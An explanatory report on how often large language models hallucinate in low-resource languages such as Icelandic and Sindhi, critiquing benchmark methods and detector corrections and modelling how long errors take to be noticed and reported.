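# Hallucination in low-resource languages and how such failures are detected

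## What counts as a hallucination, and what makes a language low-resource?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. It writes fluently whether or not what it writes is true. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the word in nearly the same way.

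Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that most evaluations of hallucination use English, which leaves open whether the findings carry over to smaller languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages. Most of them have little published text for a model to learn from or for someone who doubts an answer to check it against, and there may be few other speakers to ask.

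### False about the world, or false to the text

A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from a text the model was given to work from, such as an article the user pasted in.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Icelandic, where and when Iceland's parliament first met, and it answers, "Alþingi kom fyrst saman í Reykjavík árið 1262" ("The Althing first met in Reykjavík in 1262"). The sentence is grammatical, but it gets both the place and the year wrong, which makes it an error of fact. The parliament first met at Þingvellir in 930. Readers unfamiliar with Icelandic history would have no reason to notice the errors, and anyone who can't read Icelandic couldn't check the answer at all.

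A model makes an error of faithfulness if, for example, the same user asks it to shorten an Icelandic notice saying that the village swimming pool closes at six on Sundays, and the shorter version says eight.

An output can meet one standard and fail the other. If a pasted article about the parliament mentions no year and the summary adds "930", the summary is true but unfaithful. If the article wrongly gives 1262 and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes some of the confusion in the literature to researchers using "fact" to mean either world knowledge or whatever the source text contains. Under the second definition, the two kinds of error are the same.

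The current division comes from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which proposed it because older schemes were developed for particular tasks and fitted general-purpose chatbots poorly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it, and splits factuality errors into fabrications and contradictions of established knowledge. The terminology is not settled, though. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes in current use, and *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes writers for conflating "hallucination" with "factuality". Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different failures.

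In a small language, the distinction affects what is needed to detect an error. Anyone who reads Icelandic can catch the swimming-pool error by comparing the output with the notice. Catching "1262" also requires a reference, meaning a text or a known answer to check the output against. For questions about a community's own history, customs or places, the only reference may be its members' memory. Researchers collect such local questions (as opposed to global ones, which are of worldwide interest) into cultural-knowledge tests. These tests depend on native evaluators, who are native speakers that judge a model's writing in their language.

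### Counting errors

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hallucination rate can be the share of tokens that are hallucinated or the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated token, and Thoresen and Smart report both. These rates can differ widely. For example, if ten answers have 20 tokens each and three of the answers contain a wrong date two tokens long, the rate is 3% of tokens (6 of 200) but 30% of answers (3 of 10).

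Tokens also vary in size between languages. The programs that split text into tokens have learned mostly from large languages and break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so the same content tends to take more tokens in a small language. Thoresen and Smart warn that this can inflate token-level rates. The distortion is perhaps easier to see in the answer-level rate. If a checking program wrongly flags 1% of all correct tokens, at random, a correct answer of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If the same answer is split into 40 tokens, the chance rises to 33%.

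A hallucination detector is a program that marks an answer, or parts of one, as probably hallucinated. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it flags. Suppose 200 answers include 40 hallucinated ones, and a detector flags 50 answers, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. To compute recall, someone has to identify the 10 errors that the detector missed, which is difficult in a language with few evaluators.

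Human raters disagree too. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. The correction matters when errors are rare. If two raters each mark a random tenth of the answers as false, they will agree on 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Researchers also use kappa to compare a person with a model judge, a language model that grades language models' answers.

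A model may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know. Abstentions contain no false claims, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by answering less often. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of abstentions.

### The six resource classes

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and little labelled data, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have supplemented with the information a program should learn, such as a translation or the correct answer to a question.

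The usual resource categories come from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed 2,485 languages on two axes, unlabelled text and labelled data. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets, regardless of size, in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). In their opening example, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali, with about 18 million, had 5,500 articles and 2 datasets.

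| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost nothing labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Strong web presence, too little labelled | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
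| 4, "Underdogs" | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The classes were unreliable almost from the start. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, objected that many datasets in the two catalogues require membership fees, which exclude researchers with little money and, presumably, the languages they work on. They redrew the plot after adding datasets from Hugging Face, a public platform for models and data. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh moved from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4, only because the count included another source.

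Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, call the scheme foundational but note that it predates large language models and that the amount of web text in many languages has since changed a great deal. They instead classify languages by the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text covering more than 1,000 languages. A language with up to 5 million words is extremely low-resource, one with up to 2 billion is low-resource, one with up to 100 billion is mid-resource, and one with more is high-resource. They describe these boundaries as indicative.

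Researchers still use the 2020 classes, probably because the list is ready-made and newer datasets include the labels. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for testing multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. It counts a language without a class as low-resource if fewer than a million pairs of translated sentences are publicly available.

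The term "low-resource", which underlies these schemes, has no agreed meaning. Hellina Nigatu and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on such languages for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) and found that the term could refer to politics and money, to people and devices, to data and tools, or to how much say a community has in the technology. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion among the most-studied languages. Counting Wikipedia pages does not measure human resources, which include native speakers, linguists and language technology researchers. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for treating low-resource status as a language's state at a given time, and gives Arabic as an example of a language that may no longer be low-resource.

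### Speakers and data

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers, according to Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024). In 2014 the parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the language's digital future, and from 2019 to 2023 the state ran a language technology programme with universities and companies. The state paid the full cost of the core projects, which produced a large text corpus, parallel texts for machine translation, voice recordings and spelling tools, all licensed for anyone to build on. The country has since given OpenAI access to more than 4 billion words of Icelandic, along with tests of how well the company's models handle the language. The ministry, judging its own programme, credits this work with giving Icelandic a relative advantage in large models.

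Zamir and colleagues name Saraiki, spoken in Pakistan, and Kituba, spoken in Central Africa, as languages with millions of speakers but a poor digital presence. They name Icelandic as the opposite case, but it has a lot of digital text only relative to its population. It still has little compared with English or German, and Thoresen and Smart chose it as the language with the least training data in their comparison.

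The same mismatch appears across languages generally. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of models for it on Hugging Face. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in model numbers (both on logarithmic scales). On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Chittagonian, with some 13 million speakers, had one model. Breton, with some 200,000, had as many as Igbo, with some 31 million. Occhini and colleagues stress that a model on the platform shows that somebody made an effort for the language, but that the model may not work well. These figures therefore describe attention more than quality.

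Languages in the same resource class can differ widely in number of speakers and in how well technology supports them. Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers, shares class 1 with Gorontalo, which has 1 million. Ranathunga and de Silva found Gujarati in Google Translate, in Facebook's list of languages and in the multilingual models they examined, but found Gorontalo in none of them.

Many languages lack digital support, which is a more basic need than training data. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues estimate that more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000-plus living languages are unsupported by mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications. Their breakdown, adapted from the 2025 edition of the language catalogue Ethnologue, covers 7,829 languages. About half of these, 3,996, show no sign of digital support.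 Another 3,304 have some digital content or the means to encode their script. A further 401 also have spell-checking, localized tools or machine translation, 95 more have some speech processing as well, and only 33, including Latin, have everything up to virtual assistants.

Missing tools and missing data usually go together, since people who cannot type their language produce little text in it. But a language can be short of one and not the other. Pava and colleagues report that Mongolian has sizeable collections of text but incomplete support for its script, while Welsh has solid tools built on fairly modest collections.

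### How often, and how soon

The claim that models err more often in small languages is easily confused with the claim that their errors there take longer to be noticed. The second claim is about detection delay, the time between when a failure first appears and when someone able to act on it recognizes it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might be equally accurate in two languages but have its mistakes caught within days in one and after years in the other.

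Counting user complaints can't establish whether a model errs more often in one language than in another, because the number of reported errors is the product of how many answers people receive, what share of the answers is wrong, and what share of the wrong ones somebody both notices and reports. In an invented example, a model gives a million answers in a large language, 2% of them wrong, and users report one error in a hundred, which makes 200 reports. In a small language it gives 10,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and users report one error in a thousand, which makes one report. Even after dividing by the number of answers, the small language has half the rate of reports (one per 10,000 answers, compared with one per 5,000), although the model errs in it five times as often.

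A rise in reported errors can mislead in the same way, since it may only reflect more speakers using the model or finding somewhere to complain. Measuring how often a model errs requires drawing a sample of its answers and checking every one, including those nobody complained about.

The amount of text in a language probably affects how often a model is wrong more than how soon anyone finds out. The speed of discovery probably depends more on how many speakers read the model's answers, know the subject and can reach the developer. If so, Saraiki and Icelandic may have different problems, which a single label such as "low-resource" does not distinguish.

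## Do models hallucinate more in smaller languages?

Models probably hallucinate more in smaller languages, at least when they have to read a text in the language and answer from it. The evidence is weaker for questions that they answer from memory. In the largest comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) estimated hallucination rates for 30 languages and found them unrelated to how much text each language has online. But Thoresen and Smart tested four languages and found much higher rates in Icelandic than in English.

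The two studies suggest opposite answers to the general question, but they don't contradict each other about any particular pair of languages, because German is the only language they share. Both used automatic detectors to count errors, and much of the disagreement may come from how those detectors behave.

### Thirty languages and no trend

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated how often models hallucinate in 30 languages when they answer open questions in several sentences. Checking tens of thousands of answers by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a detector, measured how often it was wrong in each language, and adjusted its counts to correct for those errors.

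To train the detector, the researchers machine-translated FAVA, an English collection of about 30,000 passages with deliberately inserted errors, into all 30 languages. They then trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to label each token of an answer as hallucinated or not, using a Wikipedia article as the reference. The labels cover wrong names, wrong relationships, contradictions and fabrications, but also opinions and claims that the reference can't confirm. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the article omits it.

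GPT-4 wrote answers to 300 questions in each language and then inserted errors into them. Because the position of each inserted error was known, the answers served as a test set for measuring the detector's mistakes in each language. Human annotators also marked the errors for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

To estimate hallucination rates, the researchers picked long, heavily edited articles from each language's Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write two questions about each, for a total of 51,133 questions on 25,685 articles. They then put the questions to eleven small open models from six families, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

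After correction, each model hallucinated an average of 7% to 12% of its tokens. Of the 30 languages, Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%. The rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. But answer length had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1).

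Differences between the models were clearer. Overall, small models hallucinated more than large ones, and models that officially support more languages hallucinated more than those that support few. The second correlation is strong (0.88), but a correlation of that size with a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to only five data points. One of them is presumably Gemma, which officially supports only English and had the lowest rates.

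### How the correction works

A detector's raw count is wrong in two ways, because some flags fall on correct tokens and some hallucinated tokens get no flag. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues correct for both with one formula:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N}$$

Here *H* is the number of tokens the detector flags, *N* is the total number of tokens, and *P* and *R* are the detector's precision and recall in that language. Multiplying by precision removes the false flags, and dividing by recall adds back the errors the detector missed.

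Suppose a detector with an estimated precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.6 flags 100 of the 1,000 tokens in a model's answers. Then 80 of the flags are right, and since those are 60% of the real errors, there are about 133 errors, a rate of 13.3%. If the precision in that language is really 0.5 and the recall is still 0.6, only 50 flags are right, and the same answers contain about 83 errors, a rate of 8.3%.

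The correction multiplies the share of flagged tokens by *P*/*R*. In the 30-language study this multiplier averages about 1.15, but it is about 2.5 for Hebrew because the detector found only 33% of the errors in the Hebrew test set. Without the correction, I calculate that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, so most of the nearly threefold difference between the highest and lowest languages comes from the multiplier. The correction is appropriate if the detector also misses two thirds of the errors in ordinary Hebrew answers. But if it missed so many only because of the particular errors that GPT-4 inserted, Hebrew's hallucination rate may not be unusual.

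Precision also depends on how common errors are, so a figure measured on a test set full of deliberate errors may not hold for ordinary answers. Suppose a detector catches 60% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 6.4% of correct ones. On a test set where 30% of tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 0.8. On ordinary answers in two languages with true hallucination rates of 5% and 10%, it flags about 91 and 118 tokens per 1,000. Applying the formula with the test set's precision gives estimated rates of 12.1% and 15.7%. Both are too high, and the second is only 1.3 times the first when it should be twice as high.

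I don't know how much this affected the real estimates, because that depends on how many errors the test sets contained and how often the detector raised false flags in each language. But the effect tends to hide differences between languages, which would make it look as if there were no trend.

### Synthetic errors and human labels

The multipliers for 25 of the 30 languages come entirely from errors that GPT-4 inserted and labelled. The other five languages also have human labels to check against. The table gives the detector's F1 score (precision and recall combined, out of 100) and the multiplier that follows from each set of labels.

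| Language | F1, GPT-4 labels | F1, human labels | Multiplier, GPT-4 labels | Multiplier, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The detector performs much worse in every language when tested against human labels. In German, its precision falls from 92% to 58%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues expected a drop, since GPT-4 had also produced the errors in the training data. They argue that the drop has little effect on the calculated rates, because the multiplier barely changes if precision and recall fall together. For three models in the five languages, they found a correlation of 0.83 between the rates calculated from the two kinds of labels.

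This defence seems too generous to me, because the two sets of rates would correlate somewhat even if one set of multipliers were poor. Both start from the same flags on the same answers and differ only in the multiplier. The choice of multipliers can still change the comparison between languages a lot. If the detector flags 10% of tokens in both German and Turkish, the estimated rates are 10.4% for German and 10.7% for Turkish with the GPT-4 labels, but 7.9% and 11.9% with the human labels.

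The human labels weren't fully independent of GPT-4's either. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten samples before they could take part. When all five annotators for a language had marked the same 50 answers, the researchers kept the annotations closest to GPT-4's. Both choices probably make the synthetic labels look better than they are. GPT-4 had also planted the errors, and the annotators judged that 46.5% of the errors they marked were unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader. A detector could easily do worse on the mistakes that models make on their own.

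Human labels exist for only five languages, which is understandable given the expense and difficulty of annotation. Those labels cost $4,581, while GPT-4's labels for all 30 languages cost about $2,310, and most of the annotators who passed the screening left because the work was so demanding. But all five are high-resource languages, so the multipliers have no human check in low-resource languages, where the question is most interesting. The detector's weaknesses can also vary by language. *Multi-Hall-SA* (2026) reports that four models detected up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in South African languages than in English.

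### Icelandic, Danish, German and English

Thoresen and Smart studied faithfulness using MultiWikiQA, a dataset of Wikipedia passages in 306 languages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. The model gets the passage along with the question, so it mainly has to read and needs little knowledge of the world.

Thoresen and Smart trained their detectors on pairs of true and false answers. For each question, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the correct answer as a plausible false one by changing a fact, a time or a number, and recorded which characters it had changed. A random setting controlled how obvious each error should be, and most were meant to be subtle. Thoresen and Smart produced this data for 215 languages before running short of resources, and trained detectors for 30 European languages. They have published hallucination rates for four of these.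 Five open models answered 1,000 test questions in each of the four languages, and the detector for that language checked the answers for hallucinations.

Each cell below gives the share of answers with at least one flagged token, followed by the share of all tokens flagged.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% / 3% | 17% / 9% | 52% / 17% | 60% / 36% |
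| Qwen3-14B | 2% / 1% | 4% / 3% | 12% / 8% | 26% / 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% / 2% | 6% / 5% | 13% / 8% | 27% / 20% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% / 1% | 6% / 5% | 9% / 7% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% / 2% | 6% / 5% | 8% / 7% | 19% / 15% |

The languages rank in the same order for every model, by either measure. The numbers in the model names give their size in billions of parameters. Larger models mostly do better, but Qwen3-14B beats both Cogito models in German.

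These are raw counts, not corrected for the detector's precision or recall. Thoresen and Smart say that the detector may overestimate the rate, particularly in lower-resource languages, where the training data is noisier. They report that it labels about 90% of test tokens correctly in Danish and German, but they give no score for Icelandic or English, so the Icelandic detector may be less accurate.

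False flags could explain all of the Icelandic result for the larger models. If Cogito-Qwen-32B hallucinated as rarely in Icelandic as it seems to in English, the detector would have to wrongly flag roughly one in six correct Icelandic answers to produce this result. That would make it a bad detector, but no published evidence rules this out.

False flags are a less convincing explanation for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Suppose that every Icelandic answer flagged for Cogito-Qwen-32B was correct, so that the detector wrongly flags 18% of correct answers. If it wrongly flagged the same share of Qwen3-0.6B's correct answers, about 51% of that model's Icelandic answers would still have to contain a real error for the total flagged to reach 60%. The English figure is 7%. This estimate assumes that the detector is equally strict with both models, but a model that small probably writes poor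 Icelandic, and the detector may flag bad wording even where the content is right.

### Where the difference could come from

The Icelandic test asked questions about a passage, so a model that reads Icelandic badly will pick the wrong part of the passage or misunderstand the question. In the 30-language study, models answered from memory, and much of what they recalled probably came from English text. A model might give the right date for a battle whether the question is in German or Sindhi, provided that it understands the question and can write the answer. Reading could therefore suffer more than recall in smaller languages, but this is a guess, and neither study had the same models do both tasks.

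Answer length is another difference. In the reading test, the expected answer is a short piece of the passage, so the share of answers with an error is a natural measure. When answers run to several sentences and 7% to 12% of tokens are hallucinated, most answers would probably contain an error in any language, and that share would show little difference between languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues therefore had good reason to divide by length. But their rate ignores coverage, meaning how much a model tells the user, which they say they left out of the study because it is even harder to measure. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens in German with 20 hallucinated, and 60 tokens in Sindhi with 6 hallucinated. The rate is 10% in both, but the Sindhi speaker gets less than a third as much correct content.

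Word-splitting could raise or lower the measured rates. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may inflate them in small languages, but their own figures suggest that this isn't the main problem for every model. For Cogito-Qwen-32B in Icelandic, 18% of answers contain a flag and 18% of all tokens are flagged. If flagged and unflagged answers are about equally long, the detector must be flagging whole answers. Stray false flags would instead produce many answers with one or two flagged tokens each.

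The detector might still wrongly reject whole answers. It learned from correct answers that were copied exactly from the passage, but Icelandic nouns change form with their role in the sentence. For example, a passage may say that the parliament met "á Þingvöllum" ("at Þingvellir"), and a model may correctly answer "Þingvellir". I don't know whether the detector handles this well. An Icelandic speaker could find out by checking a few hundred answers.

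In longer answers, word-splitting can even make the hallucination rate look lower in a small language. For example, a 20-word sentence might contain one wrong name. If the other 19 words take one token each in German and the name takes three, 3 of the 22 tokens are hallucinated, or 14%. In a language where every word takes three tokens, the same sentence has 60 tokens, and the wrong name makes up only 5% of them. These numbers are invented, but wrong names and dates are typical hallucinations, and this kind of splitting would lower the rate in languages like Sindhi.

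The questions also differed between languages, because both studies drew them from each language's own Wikipedia. The 30-language study used only articles of at least 2,000 characters with enough collaborative editing, and dropped those that editors had tagged as unreferenced or unfinished. Hebrew supplied 999 articles and Sindhi 519. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that remain may be mostly about famous subjects, which models know well. If that made the Sindhi questions easier, it could have offset the models' weaker Sindhi. The Sindhi questions could also have been harder, since a small Wikipedia may give more of its space to local subjects, and *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, finds that most models hallucinate more on these.

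Finally, the 30 languages leave out some of the hardest cases. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had planned to include more language families, but they couldn't generate test data in low-resource languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them badly. A method that needs a model to write the language well tends to exclude the languages in which models do worst. The lack of a trend holds, at most, among languages that GPT-4 could already write.

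### The same text in different languages

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, avoided several of these problems by changing only the language of the passage. They took 150 articles that human translators had rendered from English into other languages, and had five models from five laboratories answer questions about them. The questions stayed in English, and so did the answers, so a model didn't need to write the smaller language at all. Every language had the same questions and the same correct answers.

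The score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. On the more demanding questions, it averaged 0.456 with the English passage and 0.078 less with passages in the 16 target languages, a loss of about 17%. The loss tended to be larger for languages in the lower of the six resource classes described earlier (correlation −0.594). It had no conclusive relation to how finely the tokenizer split a language, which is some evidence against word-splitting as the explanation for such gaps.

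But much of the loss appears whenever the passage is not in English. The loss was already 0.061 for Portuguese, a large and well-resourced language. The target languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese, and Swahili did better than Portuguese. So resource level matters in this test, but less than one might expect from the Icelandic figures.

A 17% loss may seem mild next to Cogito-Qwen-32B's eighteenfold rise in hallucinations from English to Icelandic, partly because of how the numbers are described. A small loss of quality and a large increase in errors can describe the same result. If 1% of English answers and 18% of Icelandic answers contain an error, the share of error-free answers falls from 99% to 82%, which is also a loss of about 17%. The match is a coincidence, since the two studies measure different things.

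Word overlap doesn't measure hallucination, because an incomplete answer or a correct answer in different words loses points just as a false one does. da Silva and Eicher also asked people to compare pairs of answers, and in 85 of 138 clear decisions they preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language. But the same people agreed with each other very little when they rated answers one at a time. The articles all come from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who translate into far more languages than most publishers, and it's hard to say how well results on religious texts carry over to other subjects. I'd still give this study a lot of weight on the direction of the effect, because it needs no hallucination detector and no assumption that different questions are equally hard.

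In much smaller languages, the failures can be so severe that the choice of metric hardly matters. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at translations into English from Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Many translations of medical conversations were entirely hallucinated. Some output was unrelated to the source, some stayed on topic without translating the sentence, and some added invented content to a real translation. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and many contained racist, sexist or violent material or misinformation. The error analysis was preliminary and covered only some of the languages, so it doesn't give a rate, but it shows how translation can fail in languages that the 30-language study couldn't have included.

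### Questions answered from memory

There is some evidence against the flat trend for recall too. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), four models were much less accurate in low-resource languages than in English on tasks that included factual recall. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, since the models might abstain more often in small languages.

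Current models don't seem to refuse much, even in smaller languages. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages and counted explicit refusals. Gemini-3-Flash never refused, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time. The older GPT-4o refused most, at 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, or 14 of 800 answers. This count leaves out noncommittal answers, and medicine may be a special case. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found much the same across 203 languages in tasks such as translation and writing short stories. The models mostly produced something wrong where they arguably should have abstained. When asked in English which languages they could handle, they gave different lists depending on how the question was worded.

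If models rarely decline to answer, then most of the lost accuracy on factual questions is probably wrong answers, and the flat trend in the 30-language study seems to reflect its method more than how models behave. This is tentative, because the accuracy and refusal figures come from different models and different questions.

The two main studies don't establish how large the effect is in the best current models, because they tested open, mostly small models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Stronger models also hallucinate outside English. On deliberately misleading questions in Arabic, *HalluScore* reports hallucination rates of 31% for GPT-5 and 35% for Claude Opus, the lowest of any models it tested. But Arabic has far more text than Icelandic or Sindhi, and without results for the same questions in English, these rates don't show how much the language contributed. The 18% to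 60% range for Icelandic is best read as a result for five models and one detector of unknown accuracy.

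## How does an error get noticed, and why might that take longer in a small language?

A developer learns of a false answer from users only if someone doubts it, finds a way to check it and reports it, and the report reaches a person who can read the language and work on fixing the model. In any language, most false answers probably never reach such a person. Models give fewer false answers in total in a small language, and there is some reason to think that a smaller share of them do.

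### Receiving and doubting the answer

Nobody can notice a model's false claim in Icelandic, such as that Iceland's parliament first met in 1262, until somebody asks a question that brings it out. Public collections of chats suggest that such questions are rare in most languages. In *ShareChat* (2025), a set of 142,808 conversations that users shared publicly, 61.8% are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. *WildChat* (2024) covers a million ChatGPT conversations, but only 68 languages appear in more than 100 of the users' prompts.

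These collections don't represent ordinary use well, because people chose to share their chats or agreed to have them recorded. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that in a sample of 600 conversations from another large public collection, Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, although each accounts for an estimated 4% to 5% of internet users. A developer who learns from such data sees very little even of languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

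The person who gets the false answer then has to doubt it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people openly question a chatbot's answers. They used a language model to classify users' replies in English conversations from ShareChat and WildChat. Of 368,644 replies to an answer with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer.

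This figure measures how often users questioned an answer, not how many errors they caught. Many of the questioned answers may have been right, and users who checked an answer elsewhere and moved on without comment were counted as accepting it. The data excluded answers that got no reply. Questioning was also concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

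*The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly found that the best predictor of whether people checked an answer was their tendency to check. Knowing more about chatbots didn't make them check more often, but it did help them when the chatbot was wrong. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often checked because an answer seemed wrong or strange, and some didn't check simple facts and general knowledge, which would include the year a parliament first met.

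There is little sign that people are much more suspicious of a language model's answers outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found a high risk of overreliance in all five languages it examined, although the degree differed.

### Finding something to check it against

Even a suspicious reader may miss the error. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four tasks with a chatbot and a search engine available. Those who relied on the chatbot alone hardly verified anything. Across all 88 sessions, using a verification tactic had almost no correlation with getting the right answer (0.03). The sample is small, but a reader is probably much less likely to recognize an error than to check for one.

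Checking a chatbot's answer may be harder in a small language. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common ways of checking were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot supplied and looking at what other internet users had said. All of these depend on published text, which is scarce in most small languages, especially on local subjects.

The chatbot often doesn't give readers a source to check. Biswas and Lin found references to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of answers, though a small audit suggests that about a third of these matches were false positives. Only 1.33% of the saved answers contained a written web address.

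Readers can sometimes notice an error without checking a source. A writer for XDA Developers asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, for the Irish word for "sandwich", and its answers included "sangwich". The writer, who says they would have struggled to hold a conversation with a native speaker, knew that this is a joking pronunciation common in Ireland and that the Irish word is *ceapaire*. Recognizing the error took little Irish but some familiarity with Ireland. The same reader might have missed a made-up word that looked more Irish.

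### Reporting it to someone who can act

Most people who notice an error probably don't report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant by 372 developers at Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. The figure is only a rough guide to how often people report errors, because it includes praise and doesn't show how many of the unrated answers were wrong.

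People complain to the chatbot itself much more often. About 7% of the developers' messages had a negative tone. *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations (9%), although the complaint could be about style or missing detail. These complaints can serve as error reports only if the chatbot's developer searches for them with a method that works in the user's language.

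Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, show how easily a search can miss complaints in other languages. They collected about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps and filtered them with English keywords, first for mentions of AI and then for phrases such as "wrong info" and "made up". Two researchers read 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 reviews that remained and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucinations. The study covered only English reviews, and its keyword filters would have missed an Icelandic complaint about "rangar upplýsingar" ("wrong information") anyway. Massenon and colleagues acknowledge that reports in other languages might look different.

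Outsiders can see less of what happens to a report once a company receives it. When OpenAI explained what went wrong with an April 2025 ChatGPT update, it described thumbs ratings as one of the aggregate measures it uses when it tests a new model on a small number of users. It had also used the ratings as a training signal for that update. One thumbs-down on an Icelandic answer barely changes such an average, and nobody can tell from it that the year was wrong. Someone who reads Icelandic could learn that from a written complaint, if it reached them. Developers publish little about who reads complaints in which languages, so the evidence is weakest for this last step.

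### The expected wait

The steps can be combined in a formula for the average time until the first useful report, meaning one that reaches somebody who understands it and can act:

$$\text{expected wait (days)} = \frac{1}{A \times e \times c \times r \times u}$$

Here *A* is the number of answers per day in the language, and *e* is the share of them that contain the error. The chance that the recipient recognizes the error is *c*, the chance that someone who recognizes it reports it is *r*, and the chance that someone able to act understands the report is *u*. The product of all five is the average number of useful reports per day. If it is 0.5, a useful report arrives every two days on average.

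The numbers below are invented. The two languages differ only in volume and in the chance that somebody understands the report.

| What happens per day | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives answers | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers contain this error (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Users recognize it (0.1) | 100 | 0.1 |
| Users report it (0.01) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Someone who can act understands (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
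| **Average wait** | **2 days** | **10,000 days** |

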